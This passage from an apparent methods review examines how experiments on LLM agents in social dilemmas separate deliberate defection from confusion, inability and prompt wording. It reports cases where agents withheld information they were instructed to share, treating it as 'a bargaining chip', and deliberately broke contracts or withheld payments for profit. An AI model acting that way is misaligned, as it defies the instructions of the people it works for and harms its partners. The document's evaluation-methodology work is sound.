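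Tewolde and colleagues also ran a Stag Hunt to validate their baseline. Mutual cooperation is the best outcome for each player in this game, so a model that defected out of habit would earn less than it could. They then simulated selection, with higher-earning models gradually replacing lower-earning ones. The average payoff rose from 3.67 to 5 in the Stag Hunt but fell to 1, the payoff of mutual defection, in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Google's Gemini 3 Flash defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma but earned the full 5 points in the population that emerged in the Stag Hunt, so its choices changed with the game. GPT-5.2 regularly failed to cooperate in the Stag Hunt as well. It may have defected out of habit, or because defection was the best response to partners it expected to defect. Either way, the payoffs explain less of GPT-5.2's behaviour than of Gemini's.

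### Models that differ behind the same baseline

Two models can both defect 100% of the time for different reasons. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, with ten samples for each decision. In the plain version, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With only ten samples, a model that cooperates 10% of the time would still show no cooperation in about a third of such tests. But eight models gave almost the same result, which also matches the baseline in *CoopEval*.

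The researchers then told each agent how similar its decisions were to its partner's, from 0% to 100%. The models responded in different ways that could not be seen in the baseline. Six of them went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, with most of the change occurring by a score of 60% to 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80%, in 70% of cases, and went back to defecting at higher scores.

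The similarity score doesn't change the payoffs, so with the partner's action held fixed, defecting earns more at every score. But an agent may treat its own choice as evidence of what its partner will choose. It might read the score s as the chance that its partner will make the same choice, and expect the partner to defect otherwise. With the payoffs from *CoopEval*, it would then expect 2s points from cooperating and 1 point from defecting, so it would cooperate if s is above 50%. If it instead expects the partner to make the opposite choice the rest of the time, the threshold is 75%.

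Kundu and colleagues found that the agent's own payoff was an important consideration throughout the models' written reasoning, and that the group's total payoff rarely came up. An agent that reasons like this cooperates because it expects to earn more, so a fall in defection here is poor evidence that the agents became more willing to make a sacrifice.

Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but described it as unavailable. For these models, comparing a high score with the plain game combines the effect of the score with the effect of mentioning similarity at all. Comparing a high score with an unavailable one better isolates the effect of the score itself.

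### Changing what defection pays

An experimenter can learn more by changing only how much an agent gains from defecting and checking whether its choices change too. An agent that maximises its own payoff should switch between defecting and cooperating only if that gain changes sign. In a one-round public goods game, an agent earns more by withholding whenever the marginal per-capita return (MPCR) is below 1, so a payoff-maximising agent contributes nothing at both 0.4 and 0.8. A flat contribution rate across this range therefore doesn't show that an agent ignores payoffs. The most informative test includes MPCRs both below and above 1.

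Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) compared marginal per-capita returns (MPCRs) of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 for a different purpose in *Behavior is Not Enough*. In one treatment, they privately asked each agent after every round what others typically contribute and what they ought to contribute, and included its answers in its next prompt. This raised contributions by 0.98, 1.06 and 1.22 tokens out of 10 at the three MPCRs. They found no evidence that the effects of their treatments varied with the MPCR (p = 0.886).

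That result concerns the differences between conditions, not the level of contributions. If agents in the control arm had contributed 4 tokens at an MPCR of 0.4 and 8 at 0.8, and the treatment had raised both by one token, the test would have given the same result, even though the agents would have responded strongly to the incentive. The result also does not establish that the treatment effects are equal. The standard error at an MPCR of 0.8 is 0.2 tokens, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference.

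*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares seven families of small open models at three stages of training, with contribution levels as the main outcome. The pretrained models had only learned to predict text. The fine-tuned ones had also learned from demonstrations, and the optimised ones had been trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds, with a stated 99% chance of another round after each. The table gives average cooperation rates at the most and least favourable payoffs in three of the games, for agents that could see up to 40 past rounds.

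| Game and change in payoffs | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods: MPCR falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | 59.8% to 57.2% | 43.2% to 33.7% | 42.2% to 31.4% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: cost of volunteering rises from 12.5% to 87.5% of the benefit | 80.6% to 70.2% | 51.9% to 42.3% | 46.0% to 33.8% |
| Donation: benefit to each of two recipients falls from 1.2 to 0.55 times the donor's cost | 54.3% to 54.3% | 15.9% to 13.4% | 11.7% to 8.7% |

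The pretrained models' rates in the public goods and donation games barely changed and were not far from the 50% that random choice would give, so they are weak evidence of cooperation. The other models responded to the MPCR, but when the cost of contributing tripled from 0.2 to 0.6 per unit, the optimised models still made about three quarters as many contributions as before.

The donation game makes it harder to attribute this response to own gain, because a donor always saves the same amount by giving nothing in a round and only the benefit to others changes. In proportion, the optimised models cooperated about a quarter less in both games. Their rate fell by 3 percentage points in the donation game and 11 in the public goods game, but that comparison can exaggerate the importance of own gain, because the donation rate started at 11.7% and had little room to fall. The models may have been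 responding to the benefit to others, or to the lower value of keeping mutual cooperation going.

Repetition also weakens the prediction for selfish agents. If partners stop contributing for good after the first defection, three players with an MPCR of 0.4 do best to keep contributing as long as the chance of another round is above 75%. With a stated chance of 99%, selfish agents could have reason to contribute at every MPCR in the study. To isolate the effect of future rounds, Liu and colleagues gave agents identical records of past play and changed only whether the instructions described a final round or possible further interaction. The agents' choices differed depending on which instructions they received.

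Choices can also respond to payoffs in ways that self-interest doesn't predict. In another condition, Konovalov and colleagues raised the payoff for failed cooperation from nothing to 50 pence. This made cooperating less risky, but the cooperation rate was 59%, compared with 70% in the baseline. When they doubled the reward to £2, which made failure more costly, the rate was 44%. Only the second difference was statistically significant for individual choices, and only 14 people took part in the £2 condition. Still, experimenters should write down which way they expect the cooperation rate to move before they change the payoffs.

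### Contributing when there is nothing to prevent

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) varied the incentive enough to change the sign of own gain. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. The target is 120 units, so a fair share is 20 per player. Players keep what they don't contribute, but if the pool ends below the target, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

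Suppose the other five players each contribute 20. If the sixth player does the same, the group reaches the target and everyone keeps 20 units. If it contributes nothing, it keeps 40(1 − p) units on average and each of the others keeps 20(1 − p). By withholding, it therefore gains 20 − 40p units on average, and the other five together lose 100p.

| Risk of catastrophe | Own gain from withholding | Harm to the other five |
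|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.9 | −16 | 90 |

With these partners, withholding is a defection only if the risk is above zero and below one half. At zero risk, withholding harms nobody, and above one half, it also harms the player who withholds.

Four of the five models contributed about a fair share at every positive risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, which lost them units and helped nobody. If the experiment had used only a risk of 0.3, their contributions would have looked like a sacrifice for the group. If it had used only a risk of 0.9, they would have looked like prudence. Because the contributions hardly changed between these two risks, they support neither interpretation.

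In separate questions, several models correctly judged whether reaching the target or contributing nothing paid better, and changed their answer as the risk changed. Their contributions still stayed about the same across risk levels, so miscalculation can't be the whole explanation. The original prompt didn't state the player's goal. When the researchers added that only the agent's own final cash payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing a fair share at high risk.

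Huynh and colleagues also varied the model's partners, using programs with fixed rules. If five partners always contribute 4, they reach the target without the model, and if they always contribute 0, the model can't reach it alone. The model's best response to either group is to contribute nothing, but none of the five models tested did. A low defection rate in this game's control arm would therefore be weak evidence of how the agents weigh their own interests against the group's.

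### Harmful choices made without gain

One might object that requiring the agent to gain from its choice is too strict. Agents can also harm others out of spite, out of fear that the others won't cooperate, or because they wrongly expect to profit. The victims lose just as much in each case, and someone deciding whether to deploy these agents would want to know about the harm.

The trust game in *CoopEval* shows how fear of a partner's defection can leave both players worse off. The first player decides whether to invest with the second, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. If the second player shares, the first gets 10 points by investing and 6 by holding back. If the second player keeps everything, the first gets 0 by investing and 4 by holding back. A first player that thinks the second is less than 50% likely to share therefore does better to hold back. If the second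 player does share, the first gets 4 points fewer than it would have by investing, and the second gets 8 fewer. Excluding this choice from the results because it lowered the first player's own score would hide a loss to both players.

The harm should certainly stay in the results. Whether the researchers also need to show an own gain depends on what they claim.

| Claim | What the researchers have to show |
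|---|---|
| The agents' choices cost the others 40 points | Harm |
| A message reduced the damage that agents did to one another | Harm in both arms |
| The game rewards agents for harming the group | Own gain and harm, whatever the agents choose |
| Agents harmed others in order to gain | Harm, an expected gain, and choices that change with that gain |
| A penalty solved a social dilemma | Own gain, harm and frequent defection in the control arm, then less defection under the penalty |

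An expected gain calculated from an agent's own beliefs can account for choices that result from fear or mistaken beliefs. If the first player in the trust game, when asked, gives a 30% chance that its partner will share, holding back has an expected gain of 1.6 points. Holding back is then consistent with self-interest even if the partner does share. A spiteful agent, by contrast, accepts a lower payoff to reduce someone else's, and calling its action "defection" would hide that motive.

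Why an agent defects also affects which remedy might work. A penalty reduces the gain from defecting, but an agent that defects out of fear may need a reason to trust its partner, and one with a mistaken belief may need only better information. A spiteful agent has already given up some of its own payoff to harm others, so a small penalty may not stop it.

### When the check fails

If agents in the control arm turn out not to gain by defecting, the researchers can change the payoffs before testing the treatment. In a Stag Hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, raising T to 5 makes defecting the dominant move, and two cooperators still earn more together than any other pair. The researchers then have to run both arms again with the new payoffs and check the new defection rate, because agents may still rarely defect even when they have a reason to.

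If rerunning the experiment is too expensive, the researchers can rename the measure. "Catches above quota" and "tokens withheld" are accurate whether or not the action increased the agent's payoff. A treatment effect on either is still a real finding about behaviour, as long as the abstract and conclusion use the same narrower name.

The researchers can also restrict the analysis to rounds in which defecting was profitable. They should keep every choice from those rounds, including the cooperative ones, so that they can calculate a defection rate. But the treatment may change which rounds qualify. Suppose defecting is profitable in 80 of 100 rounds in the control arm, and agents defect in 40 of those. The treatment makes partners more cooperative, so that defecting is profitable in only 20 rounds, and agents defect in 10 of those. The restricted defection rate is 50% in both arms, although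 the number of profitable defections has fallen by three quarters.

Reporting the number of qualifying rounds in each arm would reveal this. It is safer to select rounds by something the treatment can't affect, such as a payoff the experimenter set in advance. Alternatively, the experimenter can put agents from both arms in the same situations, with scripted partners against whom defecting is known to give the higher payoff.

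## Misunderstanding and inability recorded as defection

Even when defecting benefits an agent and harms others, the agent may defect without meaning to. The log would show the same catch of 25 fish from the five-agent lake if the agent mistook its quota for a minimum, miscalculated how fast the fish regrow, or asked for 10 in a format the program couldn't read and was given a default catch of 25.

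Economists have studied the reverse problem for decades, in people whose mistakes looked like kindness.

### Kindness and confusion in people

In a public goods game where contributing nothing earns a player the most, the player can only err by contributing too much, so researchers who treat every contribution as kindness will also count these errors as kindness.

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, separated confused contributions from deliberate ones by changing how he paid players. In one condition, he paid each player a fixed sum that depended only on their rank in tokens earned. A contribution could no longer make the group richer, and it lowered the contributor's own rank, so he took contributions in this condition as a measure of confusion. Paying by rank also draws attention to rank, so in another condition he showed players their ranks but paid them for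 their tokens as usual. He estimated that about 75% of participants cooperated on average, and that about half of these were confused about the incentives while the other half understood them and contributed anyway.

In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) had participants knowingly play with computers instead of people, so that contributing cost them money and helped nobody. If people contribute an average of 10 tokens in human groups and 5 in computer groups, confusion accounts for half of the contributions in human groups. Houser and Kurzban's estimate was also about half. The calculation assumes that people are equally confused in both conditions and that nobody is generous to a computer out of habit.

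Many players are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do, and researchers had usually attributed this to a sense of fairness. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, tested that explanation by having people play with computers, and found that they divided into the same types as when they played with people. About half were conditional cooperators with computers too, and conditional cooperators were more likely than free riders to misunderstand the game, according to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*. Participants played with computers first, and ZME Science reports that they had to click to confirm that they were now playing with real people before they could go on. Participants' behaviour in the two settings was correlated, and Burton-Chellew and colleagues could explain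 it by how well participants understood which choice earned the most.

Wang and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. Their participants had to answer every quiz question correctly before playing, and afterwards only 2.5% in one study and 4% in another misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that the result depends on the question. Wang and colleagues asked how much a player should contribute to maximise their own benefit if the others contribute 30 (the correct answer is "nothing"). Burton-Chellew and colleagues had asked whether the amount that maximises a player's earnings depends on what the others contribute (the correct answer is "no"). In Wang and colleagues' second study, 4% failed the first question and 74%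 failed the second. A player who believes that their own contribution can influence the others within the same round might pass the first and fail the second.

In a second reply, *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) noted that Wang and colleagues' participants also contributed substantially to groups of computers. Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with a shorter quiz, so they could not show that the longer one had reduced confusion.

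Some conditional cooperation seems to rest on a good understanding of the game. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, classed a quarter of their participants as strong conditional cooperators, who match the others' contributions one for one. When the incentives changed, these participants matched contributions only if doing so benefited the group as a whole. A player who had misread the payoffs would be unlikely to make that distinction.

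### How the same confusion becomes defection

Fosgaard and Wengström recommend testing whether players know which choice earns them the most and whether they know which choice earns the group the most. A player who gets the second wrong may keep their tokens without realising that this lowers the group's earnings, and the log would record them as a free rider.

Participants often misunderstand the game. In *Is intuition really cooperative?*, only 43.3% of online participants with short instructions answered both comprehension questions correctly. Longer instructions with numerical examples reduced this to 31.8%, while adding an instructional tool to the short version raised it to 51.4%. Asking people whether they understood is less reliable than testing them. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, just 2.8% said that they hadn't fully understood the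 task, but someone who misread the rules without noticing would not say so. The study also found that contributions were not uniformly random, but this doesn't rule out confusion, because people who share a mistaken belief tend to make similar choices.

Learning can also look like growing selfishness or retaliation. If players start out confused and gradually discover that contributing costs them money, their contributions fall from round to round. Burton-Chellew and Guérin found that contributions declined most when players could see their own payoffs, whether or not they could also see what others had contributed. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, reached a similar conclusion from data on 237 published games. A rising defection rate may therefore come from players who never intended to help and have only now worked out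 how the payoffs work.

### Comprehension questions for language models

*Nicer than Humans* by Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, first posted in 2024, was an early attempt to test language models' understanding. They had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against opponents that defected at random with a fixed probability. They also asked the models about the rules and payoffs, each player's moves in particular rounds, and running totals. A model that gets the previous round's moves wrong can't be retaliating for them, so these questions can rule out some explanations of a defection.

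In the five-agent lake, an experimenter could ask questions like these:

| Question to the agent | Correct answer | Error it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| May you take fewer than 10 fish? | Yes | Reading the quota as a minimum |
| If the group takes 65 fish from a full lake, how many will there be next round? | 70 | Miscalculating the regrowth |
| What did the agent with the largest catch take last round? | As in the log | Misreading the history |
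| How many fish can the group take from a full lake without lowering the next stock? | 50 | Not knowing what harms the group |
| Submit a catch of exactly 10 | The program registers 10 | Being unable to carry out the choice |

An agent that passes such a test can produce the facts when asked, but it may not use them when it chooses. In the catastrophe game of Huynh, Pham and colleagues, several models correctly judged which option had the higher payoff at each level of risk, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk. The questions may also remind the agent of something it would have overlooked, so it is safer to ask them in a separate copy of the conversation that the playing agent never sees.

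The test also does not cover every step from knowing a fact to making a choice. An agent may know that 65 fish are too many and still fail to work out how much it can take itself, given what it expects from the others. The same people showed 4% confusion on one question and 74% on the other, so an experimenter who had asked only the first would have wrongly concluded that confusion was rare.

Dropping the runs of agents that fail the comprehension check has the same drawback as keeping only the rounds in which defecting pays, because the treatment can change which runs qualify. For example, a message from another agent might explain the regrowth rule. Fosgaard and Wengström report that in people, merely describing the game as taking from a common fund instead of giving to it substantially changes the measured confusion. Experimenters should report the pass rate in each arm and keep an analysis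 that includes every run.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

Houser and Kurzban removed the benefit to others from contributing, so kindness couldn't explain a contribution. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) ruled out self-interest as an explanation for refusing to help by removing any benefit to the agent that refused.

Ten agents, all running the same model, work in a simulated company for 20 rounds. Between them they hold 100 pieces of information, and each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like in a turn, and they lose nothing by sending a piece because they keep a copy. A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it. The prompt tells every agent to maximise the total revenue of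 the system and to cooperate with the others.

With the other agents' actions held fixed, an agent gains nothing by refusing a request, while the agent that asked may be unable to finish its task. Refusing is therefore a failure to follow the instructions, but it doesn't meet the definition of defection, which requires the agent to gain. An agent might still see an advantage in refusing if it could trade the piece for something it needed, or if it wanted to finish ahead of the others, since the prompt shows each agent's revenue.

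A program that requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits every finished task completes 204 tasks. Groups of agents complete fewer, but the total doesn't show whether they failed to request pieces, send them or submit finished tasks. Yadav and colleagues therefore automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system made all the requests and the agents decided whether to answer them. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to make requests and submit tasks. The table gives the tasks completed as a share of the 204, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the share of completable tasks that agents submitted when the system made the requests.

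| Model | No automation | System makes requests | System answers requests | Completable tasks submitted when system makes requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 96.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 93.4% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 70.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 92.7% |
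| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 55.3% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash is the clearest case of inability that could be mistaken for unwillingness to help. Its agents completed under a third of the possible tasks, and their main weakness was in asking for what they needed. They completed 86.4% when the system made the requests, but did no better than before when the system supplied the answers.

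o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did very well when the system answered requests and badly when they had to do so themselves. Yadav and colleagues conclude that technical limitations cannot explain this and that the models were withholding or delaying information.

The researchers' own figures show that inability could explain more of the shortfall than that. When the system made the requests, the agents still had to submit their finished tasks, and o3's agents submitted only 42.6% of the tasks they could have. If they had submitted all of them, they would have completed about 73 tasks, or 36% of the maximum, instead of 15.2%. By the same estimate, GPT-5-mini would have reached about 26% and o3-mini about 28%. Most of the shortfall would remain, but part of what the researchers attribute to withholding was a failure to submit.

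Neither condition tests whether an agent can send. To send, an agent has to specify the recipient and each piece's exact name and value in a fixed format, which it never has to do when the system answers requests. This gap matters for o3-mini, whose agents answered 94.6% of requests and completed half of the possible tasks without automation. When the system made the requests, they answered 76.5% and completed a third as many tasks. Unwillingness to share should have held them back in both conditions, so they may instead have struggled with the number or form of the automated requests.

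A small share of unanswered requests can also do a lot of damage. In the runs without automation, o3's agents answered 60.1% of requests. If each of the four pieces a task needs has a 60% chance of arriving, all four arrive in 0.6⁴ = 13% of cases. But some unanswered requests do no harm, because another agent has already sent the piece. This is probably why the program that plays perfectly answered only 85% of requests in a version with 20 agents and still completed 400 tasks, about twice as many as with ten agents. A refusal rate can therefore overstate or understate the harm, as can a count of catches above quota.

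### What the remedies show about the cause

Yadav and colleagues also tried three changes whose effects should depend on why agents fail. They paid the sender $1,000 for each piece shared, spelled out the best policy (request what you need, send what others request, submit when ready), or hid the other agents' revenues. The bonus gives an unwilling agent a reason to send, while the explicit policy helps one that hasn't worked out what to do.

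o3 completed 34 tasks without the bonus and 100 with it, a larger increase than the 83% from the explicit policy. This fits an agent that could send pieces but saw no reason to. But o3 also submitted a larger share of the tasks it could complete, 77.4% compared with 44.6%. Dividing the tasks completed by these shares gives about 77 completable tasks without the bonus and 129 with it. So only about half of the proportional improvement came from agents having more of the pieces they needed, and the rest from submitting more of the tasks they could finish.

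GPT-5-mini improved more with the explicit policy (99%) than with the bonus (75%). Yadav and colleagues describe the model as limited by cooperation when discussing the automated conditions, but by competence when discussing the policy. The policy tells agents to send as well as to request and submit, so it could have helped with either problem. An experimenter could separate the two by giving one group only the sentence about sending and another only the sentences about requesting and submitting.

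Hiding the revenues raised o3-mini's output by 29% and o3's by 22%, which might mean that some agents had been competing for rank. But the change also removed the agents' record of their earlier private thoughts and the public system messages, so it doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

### Broken contracts

A contract puts an agent's obligations in writing, but a breach still has several possible causes. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had agents play a customer and a caterer over 11 alternating weeks of payment and production. The customer only has to pay the agreed sums, while the caterer has to buy ingredients and deliver dishes. In most versions, ingredient prices vary at random, some ingredients spoil and some orders arrive incomplete. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its own utility, which for the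 caterer is profit.

To judge performance separately from negotiation, the researchers gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and paired them with a program that keeps to the contract until the other side breaks it, then stops cooperating. Any shortfall that the contract's clauses don't excuse counts as a defection, even if the caterer is one dish short because its tomatoes spoiled. When the program itself played the caterer, it broke 2.8% of its contracts, so unavoidable bad luck may account for a small part of the recorded defection rate.

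A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then classified the first unprovoked breach in each game, using the agent's reasoning from that week and the history of orders, deliveries and payments. A breach counted as deliberate if the agent knowingly underperformed for profit. It counted as a planning failure if the agent meant to comply but lacked the ingredients or cash, or did something other than what it had planned. The remaining breaches came from misreading the terms.

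| Role and model | Games with an unprovoked breach | Deliberate | Planning failure | Misread terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 89.6% | 0% | 10.4% |
| Customer, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 96.3% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Customer, GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 94.9% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Supplier, Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 89.3% | 9.3% | 1.3% |
| Supplier, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 27.6% | 65.5% | 6.9% |
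| Supplier, GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 50.0% | 31.8% | 18.2% |

Averaged across the three models, 93.6% of customers' breaches were deliberate, compared with 55.6% of suppliers'. The difference makes sense because paying a bill takes no planning. The supplier average weights each model equally, although Claude broke far more contracts than Gemini. Counting each classified breach once raises the suppliers' deliberate share to about 66%.

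Separating deliberate breaches from other recorded breaches changes how the suppliers compare. Claude's recorded defection rate was 2.6 times Gemini's, but it breached deliberately in about 37% of games, more than eight times Gemini's rate of about 4%. The defection rate alone would greatly understate how much more willing Claude was than Gemini to break its word.

Payoffs provide an independent check on these labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, which typically withheld the final payment once it had received all the goods, earned 366 as a customer, while the complying program earned 344 in the same role. Withholding that payment benefits the customer at the supplier's expense, and the supplier can no longer respond, so the defection label fits. As suppliers, Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol earned slightly more than the complying program, which earned 49. Gemini earned only 41, as one would expect if most of its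 breaches were mistakes.

### Whether easier contracts lead to fewer breaches

If agents break contracts because the terms are too hard, they should break fewer when the terms are easier. Sajja and colleagues measured ease as the probability that a supplier following the best complying plan would meet every term. In the versions with random prices and losses, this probability ranged from 55% to 95%. The rate of unprovoked breaches stayed about the same across that range, and adding clauses that excuse or postpone a shortfall didn't lower it. They conclude that difficulty doesn't explain the breaches.

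This is good evidence that difficulty isn't the main cause, but it doesn't rule out difficulty for every model. The published comparison pools the three models, so it could hide a decline in Gemini's planning failures. The measure also describes how hard a contract is for an ideal planner, and a contract that such a planner would almost always fulfil may still be too hard for a language model that orders the wrong ingredients.

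The draws of prices and losses may also have made the contracts more alike in difficulty than their ratings suggest. If the ratings averaged 75%, the complying program should have broken about 30 of the 120 contracts in the versions with random events, or somewhat fewer if the extra clauses helped, but it broke only about 5 of all 180. The main experiments used a single random seed, which may have produced unusually favourable draws. If so, even the contracts that looked hard were usually possible to fulfil, and the flat breach rate is weak evidence about difficulty. The program's record is then better evidence, because it shows that a supplier that planned well was almost never forced to breach.

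A more direct test of ability is to ask the agents to comply. When Sajja and colleagues told agents not to breach first, or described institutions such as repeated dealings that reward compliance, defection fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The agents could therefore have fulfilled most of the contracts they broke. But when given both the instruction and the description, suppliers earned substantially less than the complying program, which suggests that they could meet the terms only with expensive plans.

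### Stated reasons as evidence of intent

An agent's written reasoning is most useful for ruling out ignorance. One supplier run by Claude Opus 5 delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs, then reasoned that losing those payments was cheaper than delivering. An agent that compares the cost of a breach with the cost of compliance knows what the contract requires. The comparison may not have caused the breach, however, since a model can write a plausible justification for something it would have done anyway. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their own agents.

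This is a real concern with their prompt, which requires each reply to include a "private thoughts" field explaining the agent's strategy. The researchers describe these thoughts as reasoning that comes before the actions, but in the sample replies the actions come first. A model that follows the samples therefore writes its actions before it explains them. The thoughts may still influence later rounds, because each agent's next prompt includes its earlier thoughts.

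The researchers searched 8,807 of these thoughts for phrases about withholding, bargaining power or putting one's own tasks first. They found them in 39.3% of o3's thoughts and in none from Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One of o3's agents wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". This is strong evidence that at least some of o3's refusals were part of a plan. The percentage is less reliable because the search counts any use of the word "leverage", and an agent might write that it will leverage a colleague's data to finish a task.

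The absence of these phrases is even weaker evidence about intent. In the runs that the researchers searched, o3-mini's agents completed just 27 tasks per run, yet only 0.1% of their thoughts matched the phrases. The agents may not have been withholding on purpose, or they may have done so without writing about it. Shi and colleagues faced the same ambiguity, because agents that broke a promise in their study usually didn't state that they knew they were breaking it.

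The person or model that reads an agent's reasoning can also misjudge it. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the contract breaches in a single pass, and it could see how each agent had acted, which may have influenced its judgement of what the agent intended. The researchers excluded 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as a customer because there was no reasoning to read. Of the remaining breaches, 94.9% were labelled deliberate. Including the excluded breaches would bring that share to 58% if none of them was deliberate and 97% if all of them were. To test the labels, a researcher could have people classify a sample without seeing the first labels, then check how often the two sets agree.

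A stated reason becomes much stronger evidence if it predicts what the agent does when the situation changes. An agent that says it is keeping a piece to bargain with should send it when the other agent has nothing to trade, or after a bargain is complete. An experimenter can also delete the line about bargaining from the thoughts the agent will see in the next round, and check whether it starts to answer requests. If an agent says it ran out of ingredients, the experimenter can refill its stock and change nothing else. If it then delivers, the breach was probably a planning failure, and if it still doesn't, the explanation was wrong.

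## Instructions and wording that produce the action

An agent may understand the five-agent lake, gain by overfishing and be able to keep to its quota, yet overfish because of how the experimenter wrote the prompt. The experimenter may have told it to catch as many fish as it could, or called the options "fish fairly" and "plunder", which imply that one is right and the other wrong. Or the model may have recognised a famous problem from its training text and given the answer it had learned. The other agents lose the same number of fish in each case, but each explanation undermines a different claim about the agent.

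| What produced the defection | Claim that fails | Claim that can still stand |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt told the agent to maximise its own payoff | The model puts itself first without being asked to | A system with this instruction harms others |
| The prompt named or moralised the options | The agent responded only to the payoffs | Agents defect when the options have these names |
| The model recognised a textbook game | The agent would defect in an unfamiliar situation with the same payoffs | Agents defect in the textbook version |

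### The goal in the prompt

In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent told to maximise its own payoff can comply only by defecting. Tewolde and colleagues gave their agents this instruction in *CoopEval*, so the near-total defection of the newer models shows that they followed it, but not what they would have done without it.

Yadav and colleagues, by contrast, instructed their agents to maximise the whole system's revenue, so an agent that refused to share information was going against its instructions. If they had told each agent to maximise its own revenue, the same refusal would have been consistent with the instructions, because sharing earned the sender nothing.

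Experimenters can't assume they know whether an instruction will raise or lower cooperation. At the smallest payoff scales in the experiment by Han and colleagues, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. At larger scales, Gemini and Claude cooperated more when told they were cooperative, the instruction made no difference to GPT, and the other two models still cooperated more when told they were selfish. The confusing wording of some prompts may explain the reversals, but an experimenter who had subtracted the expected effect of a "selfish" instruction would have corrected those results in the wrong direction.

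### Names that carry a judgement

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had copies of four older open models play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the models replied with only the name of an action, the three larger ones cooperated in every round of every run, even though the prompt stated that mutual defection is the game's equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing its choice alone. The smallest model, Llama-3-8B, nearly always defected.

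The larger models still cooperated fully when the researchers removed the game's name or rescaled the payoffs, but not when they replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels, so those two words had produced the perfect cooperation rate. The researchers also measured which action each layer of Llama-3-8B favoured. The first three quarters of the layers favoured defection. The probability of cooperating then rose to 95%, before the final layer reduced it to 39%. In Llama-3-70B, the final layer reduced it only to 82%. The rise in the later layers also depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

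The models were still not skilled self-interested players under neutral labels. In 48 games with random payoffs and neutral wording, Qwen2.5-72B played close to an equilibrium in 42% of games and Llama-3-70B in none. A fall in cooperation under neutral labels may therefore come partly from confusion, so researchers should pair the label test with a comprehension check. The form of the reply also affected choices, as Llama-3-70B went from always cooperating to almost always defecting when it had to reason step by step before choosing.

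### One payoff matrix, many prompts

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested how much a cooperation rate depends on wording that most researchers would treat as a detail. Agents played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with 30 runs per condition. They played either a copy of themselves or one of four simple programs. The researchers varied one of three parts of the prompt at a time:

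- The persona told the agent that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff, in a paragraph, a bullet list or a table.
- The framing used the standard terms, moral ones ("cooperate fairly" and "exploit"), or the language of risk.
- The memory gave the history of play as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with stricter statistical tests, reports the largest gap in cooperation between any two versions when agents played their own copies. Gaps are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks statistically significant ones.

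| Part of the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
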